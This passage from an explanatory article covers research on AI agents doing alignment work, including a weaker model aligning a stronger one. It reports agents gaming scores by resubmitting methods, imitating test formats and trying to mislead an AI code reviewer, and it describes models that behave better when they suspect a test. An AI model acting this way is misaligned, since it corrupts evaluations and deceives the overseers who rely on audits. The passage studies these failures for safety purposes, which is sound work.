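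The researchers made the scores hard to game. Each failure had three to five tests, and an agent's score was the geometric mean of its progress on them. An agent that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two of three tests, and none of it on the third, would average 60% but score zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further test from them entirely. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

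The leading method improved scores on the hidden test for all ten failures. The gains also appeared on models up to 4.7 times as large and in nearly all of the Petri audits. For seven of the failures, the researchers collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, and the agents beat the best of these ideas after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because only they could revise their methods after seeing the scores.

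In these experiments, a very capable system repaired much weaker ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tried the reverse, which is closer to the case of a more capable successor, by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's score on a Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

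This is encouraging evidence that a weaker system can do useful alignment work on a stronger one. But the two models were only two points apart on a general capability index (156 and 158), and the early version had already had some alignment training. Sonnet was also trying to score better on the same kind of audit that measured its success. People had chosen the ten failures, the audit and the rules for rejecting a method, so Sonnet never had to work out what good behaviour was.

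#### Agents that cheat on the score

A monitoring system found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a better score through random variation. Others imitated the format of a test in their training data or tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve their code. Only the resubmissions ever worked, and none of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

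The 2.4% covers only the cheating the monitor caught. Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and reviewed the suspicious cases, so the reviewer may have shared the agents' blind spots. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system more intent on high scores might tamper with the evaluation itself.

Resubmitting a method is a simple way to defeat a noisy test. If a bad method has a 5% chance of passing each time, it has a 92% chance of passing at least once in 50 independent tries. Resubmitting an invalid proof to the kernel doesn't help, because it fails every time.

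#### Models that recognise a test

Some recent models say during tests that they suspect they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, audits will understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of those, but misbehaves in 20% of the situations it believes are real. Auditors will see misbehaviour in 2% of their tests, while the rate in actual use could be 20%.

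Training can unintentionally make this worse. If the same model learned to recognise 99% of audits, the measured rate would fall from 2% to 0.2%, even though its behaviour in actual use had not changed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore rejected any method that made the larger models more aware of being tested, including in the experiment with Opus 4.8. This keeps their training from adding to the problem, but the model retains whatever ability to recognise tests it already had.

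Auditors can compare how a model behaves when it mentions suspecting a test and when it doesn't. A large difference is a clear warning, but finding no difference is harder to interpret, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. More realistic tests help, but the weaker system would have to build situations that its more capable successor couldn't distinguish from real ones. By contrast, the sum-check protocol works even when the prover knows it is being tested.

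#### Failures that nobody has measured

The agents work by trying to raise a score, so they can't work on a failure that no one has thought to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest that some failures may be too rare or too minor in today's models for anyone to have built a test for them, but become dangerous in a more capable successor. Others may appear only after days of independent work, so each attempt to fix them would take far longer than 30 minutes.

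In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that this kind of research can go wrong even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps align the next and assess whether it is safe. Important parts of the work have no clear measure of success and are hard to supervise, so people and AI systems could overlook the same systematic errors. If researchers failed to find a way to align the next system, they would know it and could decide not to use the system, but if the safety assessment contained an undetected error, they would approve the system and believe they had good evidence for doing so.
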